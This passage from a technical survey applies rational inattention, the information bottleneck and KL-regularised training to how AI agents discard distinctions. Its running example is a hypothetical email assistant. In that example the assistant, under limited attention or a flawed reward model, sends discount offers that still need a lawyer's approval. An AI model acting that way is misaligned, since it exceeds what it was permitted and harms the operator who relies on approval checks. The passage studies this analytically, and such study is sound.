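Rarity matters so little here because it reduces the information needed as well as the benefit. As with the lawyer's approval, bad news carries a lot of information but comes only with probability p, and good news carries almost none. The benefit, pL, shrinks by the same factor p, so the decision depends on how L compares with the logarithm of 1/p, as it did for the 1% warning flag.

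The argument depends on good news having almost no information cost. Matějka and McKay justify the information cost by the number of yes/no questions an agent has to ask, but a single question about a single case takes a full bit, whatever the odds. To get the average down to 0.08 bits, the agent has to pool cases, as the group tests for infection did. An agent that must ask about each case separately uses one bit, or 0.69 nats, every time. At p = 0.01, checking is worthwhile only if L exceeds 69, and at one in a million only if it exceeds about 690,000. People also seem to find unlikely signals harder to detect than the entropy cost implies.

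The theory also assumes that the agent knows the best strategy. Maćkowiak and colleagues expect it to fit repeated decisions, where an agent can learn what to look for, better than new one-off decisions. An agent has very few chances to learn from forbidden cases that come up once in a million.

Maćkowiak and Wiederholt (2014), in *Inattention to Rare Events*, reach a much harsher conclusion from a different set-up. Their agent makes a plan today for two regimes, normal times and a rare event. Tomorrow one of the two arrives, and the agent has to carry out its plan without learning anything more. Its uncertainty is about the best action in each regime, and it has κ bits to divide between them. Let p be the probability of a regime, δ the cost of a mistake in it and Ω the squared error that remains after planning. If the agent prepares for both regimes, the best division satisfies

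p(rare) × δ(rare) × Ω(rare) = p(normal) × δ(normal) × Ω(normal)

The expected loss when a regime arrives is δ × Ω, so it is inversely proportional to the regime's probability. At odds of one to a thousand, the agent's expected loss is a thousand times as large in the rare event as in normal times. If mistakes are equally harmful and initial uncertainty is equal in both regimes, an agent with 6 bits of capacity allocates 5.49 bits to normal times and 0.51 to the rare event. With less than about 4.98 bits, it would not prepare for the rare event at all. Its conduct in normal times would look excellent and would not reveal this lack of preparation.

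The two models have very different thresholds for complete neglect. The figures below for the planning model assume a capacity of 3 bits and equal initial uncertainty.

| Probability of the rare case | Ask-first: loss L below which the agent never asks | Planning ahead: cost of a mistake, relative to normal times, below which the agent prepares nothing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 4.15 | 1.5 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 6.45 | 16 |
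| 1 in 10,000 | 8.75 | 156 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 13.4 | 15,600 |

The two sets of losses are in different units, so only their growth down each column can be compared. The planning threshold grows in proportion to the odds against the event, because a bit of preparation uses a full bit of capacity whether or not the event happens. In the ask-first example, the agent learns about the case in front of it, and rare answers use little capacity on average.

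An email assistant resembles the ask-first agent when it reads a draft and judges whether it needs approval, but it plans ahead when it writes notes for the next day. A note on how to handle price changes takes up the same space every day and is useful only on days when a price comes up. The claim that an agent ignores rare events first is therefore much stronger for what it stores in advance than for what it notices as it works.

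Maćkowiak and Wiederholt find that preparing for normal times also helps in the rare event if the best actions in the two regimes are correlated, but the benefit is small unless the correlation is strong. They also find that an agent that learns the probability of the rare event from experience prepares less and less while the event doesn't occur. The same would be true of the ask-first agent. Suppose the loss it bears is 4.5 and it starts with the estimate from their numerical example, which is 1% and carries the weight of a hundred past observations. Its estimate falls with each case it observes to be permitted, and after 42 such cases in a row it stops asking.

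Limited liability, which puts a floor under the agent's payoff, shifts attention further away from the rare event. Within certain bounds on the extent of the protection, this happens even when the protection is the same in both regimes. The agent is less prepared for the rare event, so its mistakes there are larger and the floor saves it from more of the loss. Maćkowiak and Wiederholt (2018), in *Lack of preparation for rare events*, the published version of the paper, describe the resulting agents as "consciously unprepared". Their main illustration is the nuclear accident at Fukushima, where staff had to vent a reactor to prevent an explosion after an earthquake and tsunami had cut the power. The emergency manual contained no instructions for venting without electricity. Information about what to do had been available beforehand, and the management that could have had it written down was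 liable for only part of the damage.

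## What does the information bottleneck discard?

The information bottleneck derives its distortion measure from the relevance variable Y, where rational inattention used the utility of the agent's actions. If X is the original and T the compressed version, Tishby and colleagues look for the channel from X to T that minimises

I(X;T) − β I(T;Y)

The first term is the information T keeps about the original, and the second is the information it keeps about Y. β sets how many bits about the original the code will keep to gain one bit about Y, so it is the inverse of the information price λ. The designer also needs to know how often each situation occurs with each value of Y.

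The code produces T from X without seeing Y, so by the data-processing inequality T can't hold more information about Y than about X. When β is 1 or less, the reward for information about Y therefore never exceeds the penalty for information about X, so it is optimal to discard everything.

### How Y determines the distortion measure

The best code satisfies three equations at once:

p(t|x) = p(t) e^(−β D[p(y|x) ‖ p(y|t)]) / Z(x,β)

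p(t) = Σ p(x) p(t|x)

p(y|t) = Σ p(y|x) p(x|t)

Z(x,β) makes the probabilities for each x add up to one. The first two equations are the steps of the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm, except that a Kullback–Leibler divergence D, here in nats, replaces the distortion measure. D compares the prediction about Y from the original with the prediction from the compressed version. Tishby and colleagues derived this measure by setting the derivative of the objective to zero, rather than assuming it.

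The distortion measure has to be this divergence because, averaged over all situations, it equals I(X;Y) − I(T;Y), the information about Y that the compression loses. An error therefore matters only to the extent that it worsens predictions about Y. The compression can merge two situations that support the same prediction about Y without losing any information about Y.

The third equation recalculates what each compressed description implies about Y. Cycling through all three equations therefore improves the descriptions too, which Blahut–Arimoto leaves fixed. The designer still has to decide how many descriptions to allow, and the cycle may converge to a solution that isn't the best.

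### How distinctions appear as β rises

At low β, the code gives every situation the same description. As β rises, descriptions split at critical values of β. *Information Bottleneck for Gaussian Variables* (Chechik, Globerson and colleagues, 2005) gives these values exactly for Gaussian X and Y, each of which may consist of several numbers.

Their solution rearranges the details in X into separate combinations. For each combination, let u be the fraction of its variance that remains once Y is known. (If Y is a single number, only one combination can have a u below 1.) The code begins to include a combination when β reaches

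1/(1 − u)

and above that value gives it ½ log₂[(β − 1)(1 − u)/u] bits. The table applies these formulas to four values of u that Chechik and colleagues use in an illustration.

| Fraction u left unexplained by Y | Critical β | Bits at β = 1.5 | Bits at β = 4 | Bits at β = 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.11 | 1.08 | 2.38 | 3.31 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0 | 0.79 | 1.73 |
| 0.7 | 3.33 | 0 | 0.18 | 1.12 |
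| 0.9 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0.14 |

Each combination grows smoothly from zero bits, so the code carries little information about a new distinction at first. The table, read from right to left, shows the order in which the code drops combinations as the penalty on information increases.

Unlike in reverse water-filling, variance does not affect this order, because multiplying a score by ten leaves its u unchanged. The email assistant's legal-risk score may vary sixteen times as much as its formality score and still be discarded first if formality predicts Y better. A combination unrelated to Y has a u of 1 and an infinite critical β, so the code never includes it.

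The critical values of β usually have no formula outside the Gaussian case. In *Phase Transitions for the Information Bottleneck in Representation Learning*, Wu and Fischer studied representations learned from data and also observed sudden jumps in prediction accuracy as β increased.

### Two drafts with the same prospects

Suppose the assistant handles four equally common kinds of draft, and Y is whether the client signs once the draft goes out.

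| Draft | Chance that the client signs | Sending it now |
|---|---|---|
| A: a discount the lawyer has approved | 90% | Permitted |
| B: a discount still awaiting approval | 90% | Forbidden |
| C: an offer at the list price | 60% | Permitted |
| D: an offer at a raised price | 10% | Permitted |

In the first equation, the distortion depends on x only through p(y|x), the prediction x supports about Y. A and B support the same prediction, so the best code describes them the same way at every β.

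By contrast, the code merges C with A and B only while the penalty on information is high. A single entry in the notes for all three gives a signature an 80% probability. Using it loses 0.05 bits of information about Y when the draft is A or B, and 0.15 bits when it is C. The average loss over all four kinds of draft is 0.064 bits. The best notes that always use the same entry for the same kind of draft are as follows.

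| What the notes separate | Bits about the draft | Bits about Y | Best when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | β is below 2.7 |
| D from the rest | 0.81 | 0.296 | β is between 2.7 and 10.7 |
| A or B, C, and D | 1.5 | 0.360 | β is above 10.7 |
| All four | 2 | 0.360 | Never |

Separating A from B takes another half bit and adds no information about Y. Choosing entries partly at random would make the other transitions gradual and shift them, but it still wouldn't separate A from B.

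With a fixed cap on bits instead of a penalty for each one, the assistant may record approval even though it doesn't help to predict Y. A 2-bit cap leaves half a bit to spare after the assistant makes every distinction that helps to predict Y. Recording approval in that space doesn't change the objective's value, so whether the code keeps that distinction is arbitrary.

The distinction returns if Y records both whether the client signs and whether sending the draft was permitted. B then gets its own entry in the notes as soon as β exceeds 1, because each bit used to record permission is also a bit about Y. D gets its own entry at a β of about 3.1, and A and C separate at about 11. Permission, which never appeared in the notes under the earlier Y, is now the first distinction to appear, although the drafts and their frequencies are unchanged.

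A and B merge completely only if the two predictions are exactly equal. If clients signed unapproved discounts 88% of the time instead of 90%, the notes would separate A from B once β passed about 1,360. A β that high gives compression very little weight relative to prediction, though, and the distinction between approved and unapproved discounts would still be the first to disappear as β fell.

Chechik and colleagues also describe a version of the method with an irrelevance variable, which represents what the compressed version should not reveal. This adds another way to lose a distinction. Suppose the designer wants to remove routine legal wording from the notes. If that wording is more common in drafts that need approval, penalizing it also favors a code that blurs which drafts need approval.

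*The Paradox of Outcome Optimization* (2026) applies the bottleneck to language models, with Y as the reward a model receives in training. It derives that the model's internal representation collapses when the reward depends only on the outcome. On this account, rewarding a model only for signatures would not train it to distinguish A from B. But the paper describes the bottleneck objective as a conceptual surrogate for the loss that training minimises, so experiments would have to test whether trained networks discard what the theory predicts.

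### The dispute over neural networks

A neural network passes its input through layers of units that each output a number. In 2015, Tishby and Zaslavsky proposed that training such a network amounts to solving an information bottleneck, with the correct answer as Y. They expected training to have two phases. The layers would first gain information about the answer, then discard information about the input that the answer doesn't require.

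Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby reported both phases in *Opening the black box of Deep Neural Networks* (2017). They trained a small network to sort 4,096 equally likely inputs into two classes. To measure information, they divided each unit's output range into 30 bins and counted how often each combination of bins occurred. They attributed the compression phase to the randomness of the usual training method, which adjusts the network using small random samples of the data. They also suggested that compression explains why deep networks do well on inputs they haven't seen.

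Saxe, Bansal and colleagues (2019), in *On the information bottleneck theory of deep learning*, reran the experiment with the original code and disputed all three claims. The original network used the tanh function, whose output levels off at −1 and 1. As the weights grow during training, most outputs end up close to one of those limits and fall into the two outermost bins, so the measured information drops. When Saxe and colleagues replaced tanh with ReLU, which outputs zero for negative inputs and has no upper limit, the compression phase disappeared. Tanh networks showed much the same compression when trained on all the data at once, which removes the randomness. Some networks also did well on new inputs without compressing, while others compressed and did badly.

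These results stem from a problem with mutual information itself. An ordinary trained network is deterministic, so the same input always produces the same internal numbers. If the inputs are continuous, the information those numbers carry about the input is generally infinite. *Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks* (Goldfeld, van den Berg and colleagues, 2018) showed that with the 4,096 inputs of the original experiment, it stays at 12 bits, the maximum possible, throughout training. Changes in the binned estimate therefore came from the binning, which is not part of the network.

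To find out what the binned estimate had been measuring, Goldfeld and colleagues added a little random noise to each unit's output, which makes the mutual information finite and dependent on the weights. In these noisy networks, information about the input fell when training moved the internal representations of same-class inputs so close together that the noise blurred them. The binned estimate tracks this clustering in deterministic networks too. They also built a small network that compresses with a variant of ReLU, contrary to the claim that compression requires an activation function that levels off at both ends. But they agreed with Saxe and colleagues that compression may not cause good performance on new inputs. When they prevented the tanh network from clustering, it classified 98% of test inputs correctly, compared with 97% for the version that compressed.

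Another of their experiments shows how much a deterministic network can retain. The network only had to tell ten handwritten digits apart. Yet even when they reduced each unit's output to one of two values, nearly all of 10,000 images still produced a distinct pattern inside the network. The network had moved the patterns for images of the same digit closer together, but had not made them identical.

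For the four drafts, a network trained to predict signatures might therefore place A and B very close together, but someone with precise enough measurements could still tell them apart. Rounding the network's numbers, as quantisation does, could remove the remaining difference. *What do your logits know?* (2026) makes the more general point that a language model can depart from the ideal bottleneck both by losing information that is relevant to its predictions and by retaining information that isn't.

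Saxe and colleagues found one result in the theory's favour. They gave a network 100 inputs, of which only 30 were relevant to the answer. Its information about the other 70 rose early in training and then fell, even though its total information about the input didn't fall. The loss happened while the network was still learning the relevant inputs, with no separate compression phase. This result bears more directly on what an agent discards than the argument about phases does, because it concerns which information is lost rather than how much remains. However, it comes from a simple linear network and an estimate that assumes added noise.

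The dispute is unresolved. *Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks* (2022) lists later studies that found two phases with other estimators, including one on image networks by Noshad and Hero. *A Generalized Information Bottleneck Theory of Deep Learning* (2025) tries to repair the theory with synergy, the predictive power that inputs have together but not separately. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) summarizes the objections that the compression phase depends on the activation function and that estimation errors can mimic it.

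### Language models during training

Conklin, Hosking and colleagues (2026), in *Learning is Forgetting*, studied this question in large language models, where counting combinations of bins would need far too much memory. Their estimator has four steps.

1. Scale each internal vector (the list of numbers a layer produces for one fragment of text, or token) to unit length, so that only its direction matters.
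2. Compare it with 100 randomly chosen directions, and divide its weight among them according to how closely it points towards each.
3. Average the weights over many tokens and calculate the entropy of the result.
4. Repeat this for tokens that share a label, and subtract the average entropy of these groups from the total. The difference is the estimated mutual information between the vectors and the label.

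The label for information about the input is the current token, alone or with up to three tokens before it. The label for information about Y is the same number of tokens after the current one. The main results use 10,000 samples of web text.

Conklin and colleagues followed the OLMo2 models through training, using saved versions that the developers publish. In the 7-billion-parameter model, information about the following text rose first. Information about the input then fell slowly as prediction error levelled off, and the model approached the bottleneck bound. The 32-billion-parameter model behaved similarly. The 1-billion-parameter model completed the first phase but then fluctuated and drifted slowly away from the bound.

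Size may not be the only reason the small model compressed less. In the older Pythia family, whose models were trained on much less text, a 1.4-billion-parameter model went through both phases, while a 6.9-billion-parameter one was still in the expansion phase late in training. Conklin and colleagues suggest that a model needs enough parameters for the complexity of its data.

Their bound is the line I(X;T) = I(T;Y), on which every bit about the input is also a bit about what follows. It simplifies the true bound, a curve that depends on how X and Y are related, which they could compute only for vocabularies of up to 50,000 tokens. No code can get above the line, but the best possible code may lie well below it. For the four drafts, the first useful distinction gives 0.296 bits about Y for 0.81 bits about the draft, a ratio of 0.36, and no code that always uses the same entry for the same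 draft has a higher ratio. A model close to the line therefore keeps little information that doesn't help prediction, while a model far from it may keep a lot or may just have a hard prediction problem.

The estimator also shares a weakness with the older experiments. Its reference directions serve the same purpose as the bins and, like them, aren't part of the network. Conklin and colleagues say they measure a quantity that allows comparisons between models on the same data, not the true entropy of a model's representations. The two-phase pattern persisted when they used 50 directions or other texts. The measurement is also very local. Because the labels are at most four tokens wide, the method can't show whether a model retains an approval given many messages earlier.

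### What the retained information is about

Conklin and colleagues then compared 47 models on six benchmarks. The ratio of information about the following text to information about the input correlated with the models' average scores at r = 0.52. Information about the following text alone did not correlate significantly with the scores (r = 0.08).

Preference information was a much better predictor, at r = 0.76. It is an estimate of how much a model's internal vectors reveal about which of two responses to the same prompt raters preferred. Part of the correlation may come from the choice of pairs, because raters often preferred the more correct answer, and correct answers also raise benchmark scores. A correlation across models also doesn't show that adding preference information would improve any one of them.

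The instruction-following benchmark is the most relevant to oversight. It tests whether a model obeys explicit requirements, such as a word limit or a prescribed format. Closeness to the bound predicted scores on the other kinds of task, but not on this one (r = 0.07). Preference information predicted instruction-following scores moderately (r = 0.39). We would expect this if the choice of Y matters, because a model can compress ordinary text efficiently without keeping the information it needs to obey an instruction.

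Developers usually train a model on text first, then train it further to follow instructions and give responses that people prefer. This further training can change what the model keeps. In the Llama models, it consistently raised preference information while hardly changing the total information about the input. The same was true of Gemma 3, but earlier Gemma models showed no clear pattern.

### Broad categories and fine distinctions

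Shani, Soffer and colleagues (2025) asked in *From Tokens to Thoughts* whether language models draw the same distinctions as people. They used three psychology studies from the 1970s, which together cover 1,049 items in 34 categories such as furniture and birds. The studies recorded how typical of its category people consider each item. For example, people consider a robin a more typical bird than a penguin.

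The researchers clustered the items by their internal vectors in more than 40 models. The clusters matched people's categories fairly well, with an agreement of about 0.55 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect match. The match with people's judgements of typicality was much weaker. In text-generating models, the correlation was mostly below 0.15 at the input layer. The layers that separated categories best also tended to reflect typicality less well. These models therefore preserve broad categories better than differences in typicality within them.

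Shani and colleagues also report that models compress more efficiently than people. Their score adds the number of bits needed to identify an item's cluster to the average squared distance between the items in a cluster and its centre. The models' clusters scored better than the human categories at every number of clusters tested. This is partly because the distances are measured between a model's own vectors, and the clustering algorithm, k-means, works by reducing those distances. The human categories were not formed that way.

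Shani and colleagues say that they had no relevance variable, Y, for their efficiency score, so they used closeness within a cluster as a substitute for meaning. This is the kind of chosen distortion measure that Tishby and colleagues wanted to avoid, and it can't show whether people's categories are inefficient or serve a Y that the score doesn't measure. Shani and colleagues favour the second reading, suggesting that human concepts support flexible generalisation and causal reasoning. Their score had no significant correlation with performance on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, whereas the ratio Conklin and colleagues used, which does have a Y, predicted scores on a harder version of that test.

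## How are these theories applied to artificial agents?

The information bottleneck describes what an agent represents. Researchers who study artificial agents more often model what the agent does, and many of them start from Ortega and Braun's objective, in which an agent gives up utility to move away from a default policy. In a situation w, the agent chooses the probability p(a) of each action a to maximise

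Σ p(a) U(w,a) − (1/β) Σ p(a) ln [p(a)/p₀(a)]

Here U is the utility, p₀ is the default policy, and the second sum is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from p₀, in nats. β is the inverse of the information price λ, so a high β means ample resources. The objective is called the free energy, after a quantity of the same form in physics.

To find the best policy, define

p*(a) = p₀(a) e^(βU(w,a)) / Z, where Z = Σ p₀(a) e^(βU(w,a))

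Taking logarithms expresses U in terms of p*, and substituting this into the objective gives (1/β)[ln Z − D(p‖p*)]. The divergence D is never negative, and it is zero only when p equals p*. The best policy is therefore p*, the default multiplied by e^(βU) and rescaled so that the probabilities add up to one. Bhandari (2026) says in *Choice at Finite Capacity* that the agent becomes a perfect optimiser as β grows without limit and falls back on its default policy as β approaches zero.

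### Falling back on the default

Suppose the email assistant can either send a draft or hold it for the lawyer. Because of earlier training, it holds 90% of confidential drafts and 1% of all others by default. It should hold confidential drafts and drafts that offer unapproved discounts, and sending either kind loses 5. Holding an ordinary draft wastes time and loses 1. With only two actions, the odds of holding are the default odds times e^(βG), where G is how much better holding is than sending.

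| β | Holds confidential drafts | Holds unapproved discounts | Holds ordinary drafts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 1% | 1% |
| 0.2 | 96% | 2.7% | 0.8% |
| 0.5 | 99.1% | 11% | 0.6% |
| 1 | 99.9% | 60% | 0.4% |
| 2 | over 99.9% | 99.6% | 0.1% |

As β falls, the assistant starts to treat unapproved discounts like ordinary drafts but still holds nearly all confidential drafts. The two mistakes are equally bad, but the correct action is further from the default for an unapproved discount. At β = 1, the shift takes 3.0 bits, compared with 0.15 bits for a confidential draft. By the same reasoning, a norm that a model learned in training might outlast one it has only read in its notes.

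Ortega and colleagues model deliberation as a random search that produces exactly this policy. The agent draws an action from its default and accepts it with probability e^(β(U − U*)), where U* is the highest utility it could attain. If it rejects the action, it draws again. At β = 1, the assistant always accepts "hold" for an unapproved discount and accepts "send" 0.7% of the time. Because it rarely draws "hold", it needs 60 draws on average, compared with 1.1 for a confidential draft.

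### Fixed and optimised defaults

The models so far take the agent's default behaviour as given. *Bounded Rationality, Abstraction, and Hierarchical Decision-Making* (Genewein, Leibfried and colleagues, 2015) also lets the agent choose the single default that serves it best across all situations. The lemma from Tishby and colleagues implies that this default is the agent's own average behaviour. With this default, the solution becomes the choice rule of rational inattention.

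With no resources for processing information, an agent with a fixed default follows it, however bad it is, while an agent with an optimised default takes the action that is best on average. The optimised default can be less safe, because it can remove an action altogether. In the earlier example, where one case in a hundred is forbidden and λ is 1, a rationally inattentive agent that loses 4 by proceeding in a forbidden case never asks first. With a fixed default of asking 1% of the time, the same agent asks in 36% of forbidden cases.

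This is slightly worse by the agent's own objective, with a loss of 0.042 per case instead of 0.040. But an operator who loses 10 from each forbidden action now loses about 0.07 per case instead of 0.1. A habit of asking that the agent can't optimise away therefore partly makes up for an objective that sets the loss from forbidden actions too low. A default can also rule out an action entirely, since no β will bring back an action that the default gives zero probability.

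### How processing costs produce abstractions

Genewein and colleagues illustrate the value of the first few bits with an agent reaching for a cup. The agent has four possible movements: two grasp the cup cleanly, one spills half the contents and one misses. One of the clean grasps is very slightly better than the other. If the agent chooses all four movements equally often by default, it needs roughly 1 bit to favour the two clean grasps, which gets it about 95% of the maximum utility. Getting the remaining 5% takes another bit, because the agent has to single out the better grasp.

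The same trade-off makes an agent treat different situations alike, which Genewein and colleagues call abstraction. Suppose half the drafts that need legal review involve discounts and half involve confidentiality. Sending a draft to the right specialist scores 1, the wrong specialist 0, and a general lawyer 0.8. With an optimised default, the assistant sends everything to the general lawyer if each bit of information it uses deducts more than about 0.21 from the score. Just below that threshold, it switches to the specialists and picks the right one 96% of the time. The assistant thus drops the distinction between the two problems all at once, because the general lawyer is a tolerable choice for both.

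Genewein and colleagues extend the objective to systems with several processing steps. A step with few resources can adapt only a little to its input, so it must group many situations together. In a two-level hierarchy, one level can narrow the range of actions and the next can choose within that range. The assistant might first sort drafts into "legal" and "routine", each with its own default, then use its remaining information to decide what to do with each draft. If the first level sorts a draft offering a discount into "routine", the default is to send it, and the second level needs several bits to correct the mistake.

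### Training language models with a divergence penalty

The same objective appears in reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common way of training language models to give responses that people prefer. Gans (2026), in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*, describes its two parts. People compare pairs of responses, and developers train a reward model to predict their choices. They then adjust the language model π to maximise

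E[r(x,y)] − λ D(π‖π₀)

where x is the prompt, y the response, r the score from the reward model and π₀ the model before this stage. The solution is

π(y|x) = π₀(y|x) e^(r(x,y)/λ) / Z(x)

This is the free-energy solution with the earlier model as the default, which already differs from prompt to prompt.

If the reward model scores sending and holding equally, the odds between them stay at their default values. So if the default odds differ between two situations, the agent's odds still differ, even when the rewards are the same in both. Under rational inattention, by contrast, an agent treats two situations alike whenever its utilities are the same in both.

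A reward that favours the same action in every case does weaken the distinction. Suppose the reward model adds 1 point for sending any draft. The share of confidential drafts that the assistant holds falls from the default of 90% to 77% when λ is 1, and to 6% when λ is 0.2. In the free-energy theory, a lower λ means more resources. Here it weakens the distinction further, because the reward is flawed and the penalty was limiting its effect.

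### What a divergence budget can buy

Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, work out how much reward a model can gain for a given divergence from its starting point. For each prompt, the gain at the optimum is exactly

λ [D(π‖π₀) + D(π₀‖π)]

The formula follows from the solution above. Taking logarithms gives r = λ ln(π/π₀) + λ ln Z, and subtracting the average of r under π₀ from its average under π leaves the two divergences. For the unapproved discount at λ = 1, the divergences are 2.09 and 0.86 nats. Their sum, 2.95, matches the direct calculation, in which the chance of holding rises by 59 percentage points and each correct hold is worth 5.

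Earlier work had given only an upper bound on the gain, proportional to the square root of the divergence. Monteiro Paes and colleagues show that this bound is exact when rewards follow a Gaussian distribution, so doubling the gain then requires four times the divergence. They also express the gain in a form that developers can estimate from the original model's responses before any training. About a thousand responses per prompt were usually enough, but the estimate converges more slowly when λ is small because it then depends on rare high-scoring responses, which a sample may not contain.

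On two tasks, summarising Reddit posts and answering prompts designed to elicit harmful replies, Best-of-N came close to the limit throughout. This method generates N responses and returns the one with the highest score, but it needed up to nearly 10,000 responses per prompt, which is impractical in ordinary use. Three widely used training methods, PPO, GRPO and DPO, fell well short of the limit at every divergence tested. A model trained by one of them can therefore fail to make a distinction that its divergence budget allows.

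### When the reward is only a proxy

The reward model only estimates what people want. Monteiro Paes and colleagues show that its error enters the solution through the factor e^(error/λ), so lowering λ magnifies the effect of the error along with that of the true reward. Suppose holding a draft that offers an unapproved discount is better than sending it by 5, but the reward model overrates sending by 6, perhaps because raters liked prompt replies. Sending then scores higher by 1 in the training objective, the same margin as for ordinary drafts. Since the default is also the same for both kinds of draft, the trained assistant treats them identically at every λ.

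At λ = 1, a model trained on the true reward would hold 60% of unapproved discounts, while the model trained on the proxy holds 0.4%. At λ = 0.5, the shares are 99.6% and 0.1%. Monteiro Paes and colleagues say the gap in true reward grows exponentially with the size of the error and with 1/λ, but the gap must eventually level off when rewards are bounded, as they are here.

Averaging n reward models shrinks their independent errors in proportion to 1/√n. It doesn't reduce errors that all the models share, which are likely if they come from the same base model or the same raters. Monteiro Paes and colleagues also criticise the usual way of training reward models, which records which of two responses people prefer but not by how much. Even if all raters prefer holding an unapproved draft to sending it, the resulting reward can understate how serious a mistake it is to send it.

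Even a correct reward can go out of date. Gans considers a model trained on one weighting of several criteria and then judged by another. With a small λ, the model concentrates on the best response under the old weighting and seldom produces the best one under the new weighting. Gans calls the lost value a capability tax, measured against an ideal system that keeps the original model's full range of responses and picks the best one once the new weighting is known. Matching that system may take more sampling than is practical for an operator.

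### Where the analogy stops

Developers set the divergence penalty, mainly to preserve the original model's abilities. It doesn't measure how much the model can remember or process. Developers could train the same network with λ at 1 or at 0.2 without changing its number of weights or the length of its context window. If the trained assistant stays too close to its default and sends unapproved discounts, a longer context window won't correct that.

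The divergence also doesn't measure how much information the model uses. At β = 0 in the table above, the assistant never departs from its default, but it still treats confidential drafts differently from the rest. If one draft in ten is confidential, its actions carry about 0.35 bits of information about which drafts are confidential. A language model can also use a lot of information about its prompt at zero divergence, because the default policy already responds to the prompt. The penalty applies only during this stage of training, to the changes that the training makes.

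### Choosing what to learn

Other work applies rate-distortion theory to what an agent tries to learn. In reinforcement learning, an agent learns from rewards how to act in an environment it doesn't fully know. In a standard method called posterior sampling, the agent keeps beliefs about the environment. At the start of each episode, it draws one possible environment from those beliefs and acts as if it were the true one. Arumugam and Van Roy (2022), in *Deciding What to Model*, point out that such an agent keeps trying to learn everything about its environment. Their example is an environment made of many parts, where the nth part can contribute a reward of at most 1/n. The agent keeps trying to identify every part, including those that hardly affect the total reward.

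Their alternative adds a compression step. After drawing an environment, the agent simplifies it using the best lossy code for its current beliefs, then acts optimally for the simplified version. The distortion measure comes from the value equivalence principle of Grimm and colleagues, which treats two models of an environment as interchangeable if they lead to the same value calculations. Arumugam and Van Roy define distortion as the square of the largest difference in those calculations across all states. The agent can therefore ignore any feature of the environment that doesn't affect value.

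Regret is the reward an agent misses by not following the best policy from the start. For K episodes of H steps each, with a reward between 0 and 1 at every step, Arumugam and Van Roy prove that

expected regret ≤ √(Γ K R(D)) + 2KH√D

R(D) is the information, in nats, that the agent needs at the outset to identify a simplified environment with an average distortion of at most D. Γ is an upper limit on squared regret per nat learned. The square-root term is the loss while learning, and its average per episode shrinks as the number of episodes grows. The other term is the loss per episode from aiming at a simplified environment, which never shrinks. With H = 10 and D = 0.0001, this second term allows a loss of up to 0.2 per episode. Raising D gives the agent less to learn but increases this permanent loss. The bound assumes that a finite Γ exists, which Arumugam and Van Roy leave to later work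 to prove.

Suppose the email assistant doesn't know whether the company penalises sending a draft without approval. If its own reward never reflects the penalty, it has no reason to find out. If the penalty in its reward is either 0 or 0.3 with equal probability, it could assume 0.15, with a distortion of 0.15² = 0.0225. It then needs to learn the rule only if D is below 0.0225. How often unapproved drafts arise doesn't matter, because the measure uses the worst state. It therefore preserves distinctions in rare situations better than an average would, provided the reward reflects them.

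*Support sufficiency as action-sufficient compression* (2026) makes a related proposal, defining distortion as regret relative to a fully informed policy. It presents this as a complement to rational inattention, which mainly concerns what to find out before choosing.

*Bayesian Reinforcement Learning with Limited Cognitive Load* (Arumugam, Ho and colleagues, 2023) simulates an agent choosing among three actions. The agent believes their average rewards are about −1, 0 and 1, but is unsure of each. When the penalty on information is small, the agent tries all three. As the penalty grows, it stops taking the worst action, then the middle one, and settles on the action that looks best. But when the penalty is very large, it chooses among all three at random.

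Under the exact solution, an agent with an optimised default and no information should keep taking the action with the highest average payoff, so the randomness probably comes from stopping the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm after a fixed number of passes. When the penalty on information is very large, each pass hardly changes the equal starting probabilities. They then act as a fixed default, which the agent follows instead of its best guess.

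### Do trained models behave as if information were costly?

Several recent papers describe existing machines as rationally inattentive. In *Divergence-based Safety Measure for Large Language Models via Rational Inattention*, Nguyen and Zhu (2026) base their case on attention, the mechanism by which a language model weights earlier tokens when it predicts the next one. Each weight is proportional to e^(s/τ), where s is a relevance score and τ is a constant. They prove that these weights maximise the average score plus τ times the entropy of the weights, and call this a problem of the rational-inattention type.

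The proof is correct, but it establishes less than that name suggests. Rewarding entropy is equivalent to penalising divergence from a fixed default that weights every token equally, whereas a rationally inattentive agent also optimises the default. Any formula of this exponential form solves such a problem, whatever the scores are. τ is a constant that designers set from the size of the network's internal vectors. Nguyen and Zhu use the result to build a security measure and illustrate it on two small models, GPT-2 and GPT-Neo-125M. They don't test whether either model distributes its attention as a rationally inattentive agent would.

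Bhandari argues that a machine with a limited-capacity policy is the same kind of channel as a human consumer. The paper derives its results about consumer demand from theory, without data on machines. One result is that some regularities economists treat as signs of rational choice follow from the exponential form alone and would appear even if the agent's preferences were arbitrary. Finding them in a machine's choices would therefore not show that the machine weighs utility against information.

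A stricter approach is to look for choices that no such agent could make. The agent must not be able to gain by consistently replacing one action with another, or to gain overall by swapping what it learned in one task for what it learned in another. If its choices pass both tests, some combination of utility and information cost can explain them. *Rationally Inattentive Utility Maximization for Interpretable Deep Image Classification* applied these tests to image classifiers in 2021, and *Interacting Large Language Model Agents* extended them to agents built on language models in 2024. Many utilities can usually explain the same choices, so passing both tests doesn't show what the agent values.

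In *Modeling Machine Learning*, Caplin, Martin and Marx (2025) avoid part of this difficulty by using the training loss, which they control, as the utility. They trained a well-known network to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays, of which 1.3% showed the disease. They varied the weight that the loss gave to errors on pneumonia cases (0.7, 0.9 and 0.99) and averaged 400 training runs for each weight. If the network had a fixed capacity and used it as well as possible, training with a given weight should give the lowest loss under that weight. After correcting for how the weights shift the reported probabilities, they found that the networks trained at 0.7 had the lowest loss under all three weights, and they rejected the fixed-capacity model (p = 0.001).

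Caplin and colleagues could not reject a model in which the network acts as if some ways of learning were more costly than others. The evidence for that model is modest, since the losses differed by less than half a percent and the condition for costly learning held in only 53% of the resampled datasets. They call the inferred quantities pseudo-costs because these need not match any real use of computing resources. A simpler explanation may be that, with a weight of 0.99, training depends heavily on about 1,400 positive images, which could make what the network learns less reliable.

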